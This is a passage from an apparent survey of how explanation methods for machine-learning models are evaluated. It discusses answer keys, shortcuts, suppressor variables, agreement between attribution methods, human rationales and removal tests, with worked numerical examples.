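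Rahnama finds the same ambiguity in tests that remove features, randomise the model or ask people, and proposes explaining a model simple enough that the researcher can read the true attributions off its formula. In logistic regression, for instance, feature j contributes w_j·x_j to the log-odds, where w_j is its weight. If an explanation differs from these attributions, the error is in the explanation. However, as with the hand-set networks in *XAI-Units*, success on such a model is weak evidence about more complex ones.

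*ShapBPT* (2026), which proposes a Shapley method for images, runs both kinds of test. It first evaluates the method on a trained network, but acknowledges that such a network may recognise an object from partial details or weak correlations. It therefore repeats the experiment on 574 images with an artificial model whose output is the share of the object's pixels left visible. Any error in explaining this model comes from the explanation method. The second comparison leaves out one family of methods because they need access to the inside of a neural network, which the artificial model doesn't have.

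Not everyone agrees that f and g should have different explanations. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) examine sets of models that make similar predictions in different ways. They object to fixed answer keys because a fixed key rewards the same explanation for every model in the set. But they also hold that an explanation should not depend on how a model behaves on inputs unlike the data, because this allows a known form of cheating. A discriminatory model can avoid discriminating on the artificial inputs that explanation methods generate, so that its explanation does not reveal the discrimination.

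For f and g these two principles conflict. The models use different features, which calls for different explanations, but their outputs differ only on inputs that never occur in the data. The test that Rawal and colleagues propose checks how well an explanation's top-ranked features predict the model's output on real records. Because x1 and x4 are identical columns, an explanation gets the same score whichever one it names. That is reasonable if the two features will always be equal. But if x4 is a copy that someone may later stop recording, the explanation needs to tell the reader which feature the model uses, because g would fail without x4 and f would not.

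### Shortcuts, partial evidence and undertraining

Exact copies such as x4 are rare, but a model can also rely on a strongly correlated feature instead of the planted one. If training favours small weights, as it often does, the model will tend to split the weight between x1 and x4, giving 1.5·x1 + 1.5·x4, because 1.5² + 1.5² is less than 3² + 0². An answer key that lists only x1 then omits x4, which the model weights equally.

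A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label although the designer never meant it to. In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) found shortcuts in three of the four graph benchmarks they examined. The three tasks were to tell graphs containing a grid from plain ones (BA2grid), graphs containing a five-node "house" from those containing a five-node ring (BA2Motif), and graphs with both a house and a grid from graphs with only one of them (GridHouse). In all three, the average number of connections per node separates the classes perfectly. In BA2Motif, the house has six connections and the ring has five, and this difference raises the average from exactly 2 connections per node in graphs with a ring to 2.08 in graphs with a house.

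They trained three kinds of network, and each reached 100% accuracy on training and test data. GIN and GC are ordinary trained graph networks. GESN applies the same layer repeatedly, with internal weights that are set at the start and never trained. Fontanesi and colleagues scored the explanations against two answer keys, the planted pattern and the highly connected nodes that raise the average. These are the AUC scores for CAM, a method that splits a network's output into contributions from each node:

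| Task | Answer key | GESN | GIN | GC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2grid | planted pattern | 0.806 | 0.954 | 1.000 |
| BA2grid | highly connected nodes | 1.000 | 0.822 | 0.731 |
| BA2Motif | planted pattern | 0.769 | 0.911 | 0.843 |
| BA2Motif | highly connected nodes | 1.000 | 0.812 | 0.965 |
| GridHouse | planted pattern | 0.696 | 0.903 | 0.953 |
| GridHouse | highly connected nodes | 1.000 | 0.847 | 0.900 |

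CAM had mediocre scores on GESN against the planted pattern but perfect ones on all three tasks against the other answer key, which strongly suggests that GESN had learned the shortcut. On the fourth benchmark, where the classes differ in the colour of a house and their averages overlap, CAM scored at least 0.99 against the planted pattern on every network.

Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GIN and GC learned the planted patterns, but the evidence is mixed. On BA2Motif, GC's explanations from both CAM and Integrated Gradients match the highly connected nodes better than the pattern. Integrated Gradients also matches the highly connected nodes perfectly for GIN on the other two tasks, which they attribute to the method favouring such nodes when the inputs carry no information. A more serious problem is that they infer what the networks rely on from the explanations, whose accuracy is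 in doubt. A direct test on BA2Motif would be easy, because adding one connection elsewhere in a ring graph raises the average number of connections per node to 2.08 and leaves the ring intact. A network that relies on that average should then change its answer.

A model may also need only part of the planted evidence. In BA2grid, the plain graphs average fewer than 2 connections per node, and a connected graph with so few connections contains no loops. A model can therefore identify the label by detecting any loop. The smallest loop in the grid has four nodes, so an accurate explanation of a model that detects one such loop would highlight four nodes, while the reference explanation lists nine.

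This problem can remain even in a carefully designed dataset. The uninformative backgrounds in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* prevent a model from using the background instead of the shape's outline, but the model could still tell a square from a circle by a single sharp corner, without using the rest of the outline.

An undertrained model has learned only part of the rule. Suppose x1, x2 and x3 are independent and each equals 1 half the time. The best model without the product x2·x3 is 3·x1 + x2 + x3 − 0.5. It is off by 0.5 on every record but still accounts for 92% of the variance in the label. Many researchers would accept that as a good fit, although the model has missed the interaction. Removing x2 at (1,1,1,1) lowers the model's output by 1, but it lowers the rule's output by 2.

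### Suppressor variables

In all the cases so far, the model departs from the designer's intended rule. The planted answer can also be disputed when the model is the best possible. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two features. The target Y and the feature x2 are independent, and x1 = Y − x2. The best linear model is x1 + x2, which recovers Y exactly. Here x2 is a suppressor variable, a feature that has no association with the target but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature.

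For example, let Y be 1 or −1 with equal probability and let x2 have mean 0 and variance 4. A linear model explains none of the variance in Y with x2 alone, 20% with x1 alone, and all of it with both. On a record with Y = 1 and x2 = 2, x1 is −1. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, both measured from zero, give x1 a value of −1 and x2 a value of 2. So x2 gets the larger value although it carries no information about Y on its own, and x1, which is informative, appears to count against the correct answer.

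This can happen even when the cancellation is imperfect. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, x1 is the target plus noise, and x2 is pure noise correlated with the noise in x1. With their noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the best weights are 0.70 for x1 and −0.71 for x2. They illustrate this with a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the blood pressure reading.

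Haufe and colleagues argue that an explanation should give a feature importance only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. If age is highlighted but has no association with the disease, a doctor may reject a sound model, and a scientist may report a link that does not exist. A patient could also receive advice to change something that has no effect on the illness. They list the gradient, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients among the methods that give importance to suppressors, though for Shapley values the result may depend on how the calculation treats unknown features. They also list pixel flipping, a removal test used to score explanations, so an explanation that gives suppressors no importance may score lower on this test.

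They add that one cannot tell from the weights alone what a feature is for. If x1 and x2 were independent, the same weights of 1 and 1 would mean that the model was combining two pieces of evidence, but here the data show that it is cancelling noise. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) offers a benchmark of this kind, with code that regenerates all its data. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same two-feature case with a sign changed, and the term "false-positive" in its title implies that crediting x2 is an error.

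Rahnama takes the opposing view, that an explanation must report whatever the model uses. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also want explanations to describe how the model makes its prediction, even if it relies on spurious correlations. The sensitivity axiom, from the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients, has the same consequence. It requires that if two inputs differ in one feature and the model's outputs differ, that feature receives some importance. The inputs (−1, 2) and (−1, 0) differ only in x2, and the model's outputs are 1 and −1, so the axiom requires assigning importance to x2. The rule that Haufe and colleagues propose forbids this. Haufe and colleagues regard such axioms as useful sanity checks that do not establish whether an explanation is correct.

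Much of the dispute arises because "changing x2" can mean two things. If x2 changes in the world from 2 to 5, x1 changes with it from −1 to −4, and the output stays at 1. If someone instead edits only x2 in the model's input, from 2 to 5, x1 stays at −1 and the output becomes 4. Haufe and colleagues mean the first kind of change when they say that the model is invariant to x2, while removal tests use the second kind.

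The second meaning is the right one for a test of faithfulness. The model computes x1 + x2, and if the instrument that records x2 broke and returned zero, the prediction for this record would change sign. An explanation that gave x2 no importance would leave out this dependence. Haufe and colleagues are right about another very common use, in which people read an attribution as a list of features related to the disease. A benchmark with suppressors can test for either meaning, as long as its designer states which one before scoring.

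### Four checks to run before scoring

*A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks* (Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure for graphs as training a network to high test accuracy, running the explanation method and comparing the result with the planted answer. As a safeguard, the paper's own benchmark uses patterns from real molecules that graph networks can learn. But a network that can learn a pattern may still learn something else, and test accuracy will not reveal this if the test data contain the same correlations as the training data.

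The models below all fit the four-feature data, and four of them fit it perfectly. The error is the average absolute difference from the rule, and the drops are for the input (1,1,1,1).

| Model | Error, original data | Error, x4 independent of x1 | Drop, x1 set to 0 | Drop, x4 set to 0 | Drop, x2 set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f: 3·x1 + 2·x2·x3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| g: 3·x4 + 2·x2·x3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
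| Split: 1.5·x1 + 1.5·x4 + 2·x2·x3 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Either: 3·max(x1, x4) + 2·x2·x3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Undertrained: 3·x1 + x2 + x3 − 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

**Accuracy on data that breaks the correlation.** The researcher generates new records in which x4 no longer follows x1, labels them by the same rule and measures the error again. The error rises if the model relies on x4, as the middle three rows show. Good accuracy on the new records does not fully establish that the model relies on the planted features, because the undertrained model also does no worse than before. The error may also rise for reasons unrelated to x4, because the new records are out-of-distribution inputs for a trained network. Changing x4 alone on individual records will show whether it is the cause.

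The researcher can **intervene on each feature**, changing one at a time over many records, and compare the change in the model's output with the change in the rule's output. A problem is likely if a planted feature has no effect, an unplanted feature has one, or an effect is the wrong size, as with x2 in the undertrained model. Changing one feature at a time can miss a feature the model relies on if another can substitute for it. In the "either" model, setting only x1 or only x4 to zero does nothing, but setting both to zero lowers the output by 3, so the researcher also needs to change correlated features together.

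Research on training data also needs intervention. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) asks which artificial training tasks shaped a given behaviour in models for tabular data. The origin of every task is recorded, but the paper warns that this is not causal ground truth, because two tasks with the same origin may affect training very differently. The paper therefore tests influence by removing tasks, retraining the model and measuring what changes.

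Training with several seeds tests whether the model learns the same function each time. The seed sets the random starting weights and the order of the data. With x1 and x4 identical, one seed may produce a model close to f and another a model close to g. The check fails if models with equal accuracy respond differently to the same interventions. A single answer key is then wrong for some of them, and an explanation method's average score will partly reflect how often each kind of model turned up. If the models respond the same way across seeds and the explanation scores still vary, the explanation method is the more likely cause.

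Training with too few seeds can miss a shortcut. If one training run in five learns a shortcut, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of five runs will learn it (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and about a one-in-ten chance with ten runs. Faber and colleagues' code repeats each experiment ten times by default. Agreement between seeds is only modest reassurance, because an architecture may lead to the same shortcut every time, as GESN appears to, so a second architecture is worth training too.

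Before the main training, the researcher checks whether the label can be predicted without the planted features. They train a simple classifier on everything else, such as the background of an image or the average number of connections in a graph. Accuracy above chance means that the label has leaked into these other features. On BA2grid, BA2Motif and GridHouse, a single threshold on the average number of connections would score 100%. The researcher then regenerates the data to remove the leak, for example by adding connections to the ring graphs until both classes have the same average, and runs the other checks on a newly trained model. To test whether part of the planted pattern is enough for the model, the researcher can hide pieces of it in turn. If the model is still right with half the pattern hidden, the reference explanation probably includes more than the model needs.

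Intervening on either a shortcut or a suppressor changes the model's output, but the same classifier helps to distinguish them. A shortcut predicts the label by itself, while a suppressor improves accuracy only alongside the feature whose noise it cancels.

If a model fails this check and the data cannot be fixed, the planted features are no longer a fair reference for judging explanations of that model. The researcher can discard the model or calculate a new reference from the model's responses to interventions, as FunnyBirds and the framework by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues do.

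## Comparing an explanation with a reference explanation

With generated data, researchers can take the reference explanation from the rule that produced the data or from the model's response to interventions. With other data, the most authoritative source is an exact calculation of the quantity that the explanation method estimates, followed in order by the parameters of a model simple enough to read, the output of an established method, and the words or image regions that people marked as important. Researchers learn less about the model from a match with a lower-ranked source.

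### Measuring the match

The earlier model f = 3·x1 + 2·x2·x3 has Shapley values (3,1,1,0) at (1,1,1,1). The model g, which uses x4 in place of x1, has Shapley values (0,1,1,3) at the same point. Suppose a researcher scores one of these explanations against the other.

Kendall's tau (τ) compares the order of the features. It is the number of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. If the researcher breaks the tie between x2 and x3 by index, the features rank 1, 2, 3, 4 in the explanation of f and 4, 2, 3, 1 in the explanation of g. Only x2 and x3 are in the same order in both, and only because of the tie-break. This gives τ = (1 − 5)/6 = −0.67, although each explanation is faithful to its own model. Tau-b,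 a variant that corrects for ties, gives −1.

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked features that two explanations have in common. Here the top two features are x1 and x2 for f, and x4 and x2 for g, so the overlap is 0.5. This is no better than chance, because the expected overlap for a random ranking is k divided by the number of features, which is 2/4 here.

Pearson correlation compares the numbers themselves and is −0.89 for these two explanations. For (3,1,1,0) and (3,2,2,0), the two correct answers for f, it is 0.89, while τ is 1 because they rank the features identically.

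Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, argue for Pearson correlation with an invented example. Two methods explain why a model classifies "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great" as positive. They give "great" scores of 1.00 and 0.80, and they give the other six words scores from 0.01 to 0.06 in opposite orders. Pearson correlation is 0.99, but Kendall's τ is −0.43, because 15 of the 21 word pairs involve only unimportant words. Pearson correlation is the better measure for a reader who wants to know which word mattered. But when both methods score one word far above the rest, it stays close to 1 however much they disagree about the other words, so a rank measure is worth reporting too.

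### An exact calculation

Many explanation methods, such as KernelSHAP, approximate something that would take too long to calculate in full. Implementations of Integrated Gradients likewise replace an integral with a finite sum. On a small enough problem, a researcher can do the full calculation and use the result as the reference explanation.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the assumptions behind attribution methods, gives an example with one feature, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). At x = 1, with zero as the replacement value, Integrated Gradients should give 0.993, the whole change in the output. A program can approximate the integral by taking the slope at the end of each of n equal steps. With one step it gets only 0.034, because the curve has nearly levelled off at x = 1. It gets 0.766 with ten steps and 0.969 with a hundred. Comparing these results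 with the exact value shows how many steps are enough.

TreeSHAP calculates exact Shapley values for large collections of decision trees in a reasonable time, so the model does not always have to be tiny. For other models, a run with much more computation can serve as the reference in place of the exact answer. One of the specimen reports by Sarpong and Commey compares Integrated Gradients at 200 steps with a run at 2,000 steps.

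A match with an exact reference shows that the program calculates the intended quantity, but not that this quantity answers the reader's question. When features are correlated, the same model has more than one exact set of Shapley values, such as the (1.5, 0.5) and (2, 0) found earlier.

### Models that can be read directly

Logistic regression offers two reference explanations, the coefficients and the contributions to the log-odds, where each contribution is a coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. They can be very different. In f, the coefficient of x1 is 3, but x1 contributes 0 on a record with x1 = 0. The coefficient measures how the output would respond if x1 changed, while the contribution measures how much x1 added to the output for this record.

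In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) used contributions rather than coefficients as the reference explanation. They illustrated the difference with a model trained on the logical AND of two features. Both coefficients are 0.422, but at (1,0) the contributions are 0.422 and 0. They also used naive Bayes, a classifier that treats features as independent within each class. In naive Bayes, a feature's contribution is the logarithm of how many times more likely its value is in one class than in the other.

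They trained both kinds of model on 20 tabular datasets and explained the log-odds with LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance (LPI), which replaces a feature's value with values from other records and averages the change in output. The table shows the Spearman correlation (Pearson correlation applied to ranks) between each method's attributions and the true contributions, ignoring signs and averaging over the datasets. The rows differ in how the researchers scaled the numerical features before training.

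| Model and scaling | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, standardised | 0.497 | 0.396 | 0.550 |
| Logistic regression, min-max | 0.150 | 0.397 | 0.165 |
| Logistic regression, robust | 0.315 | 0.618 | 0.303 |
| Naive Bayes, standardised | 0.552 | 0.401 | 0.629 |
| Naive Bayes, min-max | 0.641 | 0.414 | 0.626 |
| Naive Bayes, robust | 0.596 | 0.401 | 0.628 |

These are low scores for such simple models, and some individual results are worse. With standardised features, SHAP averaged −0.30 for logistic regression on an insurance dataset, and LIME averaged −0.26 for naive Bayes on a spam email dataset. The ranking also depended on the measure, with LPI best by Spearman correlation and LIME best by both Euclidean and cosine similarity. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues regard the test as a first check on a new method, to be followed by others.

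But a method can score low here without having made a mistake. SHAP normally measures a feature's contribution from its average in the data, while the answer key measures it from zero. Over the four possible records of the AND example, each feature averages 0.5, so the exact Shapley values at (1,0) are 0.422 × 0.5 = 0.211 and 0.422 × (−0.5) = −0.211. The two features tie in magnitude, but the answer key gives all the credit to x1, so SHAP would lose marks.

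Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues defend their reference explanation as the only decomposition that the model uses, but this is true only for a given coding of the features. Swapping 0 and 1 in the coding of x2, and adjusting the model to match, leaves every prediction the same but changes x2's contribution at this record from 0 to −0.422.

This may also help explain why scaling matters so much for logistic regression and so little for naive Bayes, which the paper leaves open. Standardising puts zero at a feature's mean, min-max scaling at its lowest value, and robust scaling usually at its median. Moving the zero changes the logistic regression contributions, so the reference explanation differs for each scaling. The naive Bayes contributions stay the same, because shifting or stretching a feature does not change how much more likely a value is in one class than in the other. This cannot be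 the whole explanation, since SHAP's average for logistic regression hardly differs between standardised and min-max features.

### OpenXAI and its choice of coefficients

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark built around such comparisons. It includes seven real datasets on subjects such as credit, reoffending and heart disease, a synthetic data generator, trained models (neural networks and logistic regressions), and six attribution methods, plus random attributions as a negative control.

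Several of its scores are versions of those above. Feature Agreement is top-k overlap. Rank Agreement also requires each shared feature to have the same position, Sign Agreement requires it to have the same sign, and Signed Rank Agreement requires both. Pairwise Rank Agreement is the share of feature pairs that are in the same order in both explanations. The random control matters because the datasets have different numbers of features. A random top five overlaps with the true top five by 0.63 on average for the diabetes dataset, which has 8 features, but by only 0.08 for the German credit dataset, which has 60 after encoding.

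For logistic regression, the benchmark uses the coefficients as the reference. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) objects that this makes the same explanation ideal for every record. It also argues that the choice favours LIME and gradient methods, which can recover the coefficients exactly. In its tests with the benchmark's public code, those methods gave the same importances regardless of the feature values.

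The objection holds for the leaderboard. As with the one-step answer key for the synthetic tabular data, the gradient matches the reference by construction. A method that reports contributions loses points whenever the feature values change the order of importance.

For the synthetic data, the reference explanation is the set of features that determine the label in each cluster of records. Agarwal and colleagues state that any accurate model will rely on these features, because the 20 features are independent and the clusters are well separated. Rahnama's example, in which a trained network used a different feature, suggests that this is less certain than they state.

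### Agreement as evaluation

Large networks have no coefficients that a person can read as an explanation, so researchers often compare a new method's output with the output of established methods. Judging the new method by how closely the outputs match is called agreement as evaluation. This practice became common through a dispute about attention. Many language models compute attention weights, which set how much each word's internal representation counts at a given step. The weights for a text are positive and add up to 1, so they look like a ready-made attribution.

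In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights were faithful explanations, they should correlate with other measures of importance. They trained a BiLSTM, a network that reads text in both directions, to classify text, answer questions and judge whether one sentence implies another. They then compared its attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure the change in output after removing one word.

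The mean τ between attention and gradients was mostly between 0.17 and 0.47, but only about 0.1 when the task was to tell hockey posts from baseball posts. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than attention did with either, by more than 0.2 on average. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, attention and gradients correlated much more strongly, at 0.48 to 0.84.

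Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not sufficient to interpret a network, but they considered the comparison instructive because both have a known meaning. In another test, which needs no reference explanation, they searched for different attention weights that would give the same output, and often found them. For one negative film review, the output was 0.01 whether the attention fell on words such as "waste" or on words such as "was".

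In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter describe the correlation test as a test of consistency, which assumes that attention is valid only if it correlates well with other measures. They also note that searching for alternative weights detaches the weights from the parameters that compute them.

Later papers cited closer agreement between attention and a few established methods as evidence that they had made attention more faithful. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) used five datasets to ask whether the established methods agree with one another. Two contain film reviews to classify as positive or negative (IMDb and SST-2), two contain sentence pairs in which one sentence may imply the other (MNLI and SNLI), and one contains pairs of Quora questions that may be duplicates.

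They trained a BiLSTM and DistilBERT, a small transformer, three times each on every dataset, using different seeds. For each trained model, they explained 500 random test examples with attention, LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP, Grad-SHAP (based on Integrated Gradients) and Deep-SHAP (based on DeepLIFT). For each pair of methods, the table gives the lowest and highest of the five datasets' mean τ values.

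| Pair of methods | DistilBERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and any of the other five | 0.05 to 0.27 | 0.01 to 0.32 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.00 to 0.15 | 0.17 to 0.59 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.11 to 0.29 | 0.21 to 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 to 0.22 | 0.25 to 0.87 |
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.39 to 0.55 | 0.65 to 0.97 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.58 to 0.87 |
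| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04 to 0.18 | 0.22 to 0.81 |

The lowest value, 0.003, is for LIME and DeepLIFT on DistilBERT's Quora outputs, which means they put about 50.2% of word pairs in the same order, when chance would give 50%. On DistilBERT, attention agreed with the five other methods about as well as they agreed with one another, so if low agreement disqualified attention as an explanation of this model, it would disqualify the established methods too. *Order in the Court* (2021), an earlier version of the study by Neely and colleagues, gives averages of 0.166 with attention and 0.109 without it, leaving out pairs of methods in which one is built on the other.

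Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are both meant to approximate Shapley values, but on DistilBERT they barely agree with each other. The pairs with the highest agreement are each of these methods and the method it is based on, which agree moderately. Agreement here seems to come more from a shared design than from a shared aim. A new method adapted from Integrated Gradients would therefore probably score well against Integrated Gradients even if both were wrong.

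Neely and colleagues also object to τ. For one film review, nearly all the methods highlighted the word "technically" and the heat maps looked much alike, yet the average τ was 0.01 because the methods ranked the remaining words differently. They do not think comparing only the top k words solves this, since nobody has a reliable way to choose k and the published results are mixed. More fundamentally, they object that using agreement to evaluate explanations assumes a single ideal ranking. When two words together make one sentence contradict another, for example, it is unclear which word should rank higher.

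### When disagreement is informative

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues report that 84% of the practitioners they interviewed had encountered explanations that disagreed, which they named the disagreement problem. Someone with two conflicting explanations has little basis for deciding which to trust, if either.

When two explanations differ, at least one must be wrong only if both methods estimate the same quantity. Jukić and colleagues argue that at least one must always be wrong, because in their view a trained model can have only one ranking of features for a given output. The sine rule from the synthetic tabular data is a counterexample, since its most important feature by one definition was its least important by another.

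Sarpong and Commey make that condition a rule. For them, disagreement is informative only when the methods define a missing feature in the same way and use the same replacement value, path and distribution of perturbations. Before reporting a disagreement, they would have a researcher check three things:

1. Both methods explain the same output number and divide the input into the same features.
2. Both use the same definition of a missing feature and the same replacement value.
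3. Each method's approximation error is small, measured against a run with a larger budget.

By this standard, the low agreement between LIME and DeepLIFT on DistilBERT proves little, because the two methods calculate different things. The low agreement between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP is more worrying. If both are meant to approximate the same Shapley values, at least one of them is probably approximating them badly on this model. Neely and colleagues did not report a comparison with a larger budget, which would show which method is inaccurate. Where a method needs a replacement value, they used the padding token.

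The survey proposes a ten-item reporting checklist so that readers can make such checks. The first three items specify the question: the model and the output number, what counts as a feature, and the replacement value or the distribution it comes from. The next four specify the method: how it defines a missing feature, the path or sampling scheme, which axioms it satisfies, and the sample size and seeds. The last three cover the evidence: whether randomising the model or the labels changes the explanation, scores for faithfulness and stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

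The checklist is Sarpong and Commey's proposal, not an agreed standard. In the four-feature example, a reader who saw one method give x2 a value of 2 and another give it 1 might suspect an error, but reports that followed the checklist would show that the two methods had measured different things.

Agreement also depends on the model. In the study by Neely and colleagues, LIME, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT agreed fairly well on a BiLSTM's predictions for film reviews, with τ between 0.47 and 0.87. Methods that treat interactions differently will give the same answer when the model has none. For the sum 3·x1 + x2 + x3, which ignores x4, one-at-a-time removal, the gradient, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients from zero all give (3,1,1,0) at (1,1,1,1).

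Researchers can therefore raise agreement by changing the model. Jukić and colleagues penalised networks during training for giving different words similar internal representations. On one set of questions, the mean τ between methods for the BiLSTM rose from 0.37 to 0.77. The penalty usually caused little loss of accuracy. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) introduces a training setting that lets developers control how much the methods disagree. A model trained for agreement may be easier to explain, but high agreement is then no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right.

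Changing how much is explained at once can have a similar effect. Aswani and Shetty (2024), in *Explainable News Summarization*, compared four methods on 500 articles from each of two news datasets and found that the methods disagreed considerably about which sentences shaped a summary. Splitting each article into segments and explaining the summary of each segment separately reduced the disagreement. Some of that reduction may be due to chance, because two random selections of three sentences overlap by 15% on average in an article of twenty sentences and by 60% in a segment of five.

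### Words and regions marked by people

Neely and colleagues suggest replacing agreement with having people check whether explanations fit human intuition for the task. This is reasonable advice for choosing an explanation that users will accept, but it tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. *Order in the Court* had recommended diagnostic tests instead, and said that rank correlation evaluates explanations objectively only when a true ranking is available.

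Researchers can collect human judgements in advance and reuse them, so later tests need no participants. ERASER, a benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues, covers several language tasks and supplies rationales, which are passages that annotators marked as justifying the label. *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification* (Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro, 2022) describes the usual ways of scoring explanations against such rationales. If an explanation selects words, the researcher can calculate precision, recall and F1, or intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of words in both the explanation and the rationale divided by the number in either. If it gives every word a score, the researcher can vary the cut-off and calculate the area under the precision-recall curve.

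These measures need only a yes or no for each word, which annotators can provide. They can usually say that "brilliant" supports a positive review, but they may have no view on whether "and" matters more than "by".

The pointing game is a similar test for images. A researcher finds the pixel with the highest attribution and checks whether it lies inside the box that an annotator drew around the object. The score is the share of images in which it does. Random maps and maps that always peak at the centre are useful negative controls because neither uses the model. If the box covers 40% of the image, a random map has a 40% chance of a hit. A map that peaks at the centre may do better if the objects tend to be in the middle.

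Schlegel and colleagues classify overlap with human rationales as a measure of plausibility, because it does not show whether the model used the words people marked. Sarpong and Commey make the same criticism of the pointing game and of IoU on images, and note that a method can have a perfect IoU and still be unfaithful.

The newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting" shows that an accurate explanation can score much lower than an inaccurate one. Suppose annotators mark four words about religion in a post. One explanation selects the header words "Posting", "Host" and "Re" and one of the marked words, for an F1 of 0.25 and an IoU of 1/7, or 0.14. Another selects "Posting" and three of the marked words, for an F1 of 0.75 and an IoU of 3/5, or 0.60. If the classifier depends mainly on the three header words, the first explanation is the accurate one despite its lower scores.

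No adjustment to the measure can fix this. An explanation gets a perfect score only if it selects exactly the words that people marked, so it can also be faithful only if the model relies on exactly those words. When a model uses a shortcut that annotators would never mark, a faithful explanation has to include the shortcut and therefore scores lower. Schlegel and colleagues also cite evidence that human rationales do not always do well on tests that remove words from the input, which is another reason not to treat them as ground truth.

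Explanations written as sentences add another difficulty, because the researcher has to compare two texts. Measures of shared wording can give a high score to a sentence that uses similar words but means something different, and a low score to a good paraphrase. Schlegel and colleagues point out that copying the input can outperform systems designed to write explanations.

Annotations are more useful for testing the model. If a researcher has established that an explanation is faithful, poor overlap with the rationale is a sign that the model reached its answer from the wrong evidence. Schlegel and colleagues propose adding rationales to large classification benchmarks partly to check whether a classifier reaches correct answers from the right evidence.

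For text, researchers can obtain reference words that the model is known to use. In a procedure by Bastings and colleagues, which Sarpong and Commey recommend for debugging, the researcher inserts artificial words that predict the label, confirms that the trained model relies on them, and checks whether the explanation ranks them near the top. An explanation that accurately identifies a shortcut therefore scores well. However, Jukić and colleagues note that the reference covers only the few inserted words and gives no information about the relative importance of the others.

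## Removing inputs and measuring the change in the output

When no reliable reference explanation exists, researchers can test an explanation by removing input features, running the model again and measuring how much the output changes. If the explanation ranks the features correctly, removing the top-ranked ones should change the output more than removing others. Researchers also remove components inside a network, which is called ablation, and measure the change in the same way.

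In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) argued for such tests over comparisons with boxes drawn by annotators, because the tests give a good score to an explanation that correctly shows that a classifier relies on the background, such as the road under a car.

### Five choices

The researcher has to decide, in this order:

1. which output to track
2. what to remove at a time, such as a pixel or a word
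3. what to put in its place
4. how much to remove at each step
5. how to turn the results into one number

Tests on a classifier usually measure the probability of the class it originally predicted. This probability always lies between 0 and 1, so results from different inputs are easy to average, but it barely changes when the model is very confident. Suppose the score f = 3·x1 + 2·x2·x3 from the earlier example is the log-odds of a yes/no classifier. Removing x1 at (1,1,1,1) lowers the score from 5 to 2, but the probability only falls from 0.993 to 0.881. Measuring the raw score (the logit) instead captures the full change, but the score has no fixed range, so a few inputs with large scores can dominate an average. A third option is to record only whether the predicted class changes. This suits cases where only the decision matters, such as a loan refusal, but misses changes that don't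 flip the class.

Object detectors have no single class probability to track, so *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) measures how similar the model's output on the altered image is to the original detection.

Removing smaller units tests the ranking in more detail, but Petsiuk and colleagues warn that masking pixels independently can have adversarial effects, where slight changes to the pixels shift the output a lot. Masking patches of pixels instead reduces this risk but cannot distinguish explanations that differ only within a patch. In text, the natural unit is a word or a token (a word or piece of a word), or a sentence if the document is long.

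Common replacement values include zeros, the average input, a sample from the training data and a blurred image. Sarpong and Commey also list a paraphrase as an option for sentences. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant value when removing pixels, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. When adding pixels, they started from a blurred image, because the classifier may classify an oval piece of a photograph on a plain canvas as a balloon. They noted that starting from a blurred image gave every method a higher score.

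The choice of step size is mostly a matter of computing time. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so removing one at a time takes over 50,000 runs of the model per explanation, while removing 5% at a time takes 20. Some researchers also stop before removing every pixel. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) mentions studies that stopped after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. Stopping early concentrates the test on the features a reader is most likely to look at. It may change the score less than expected, since *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) observes that the first steps largely determine the score.

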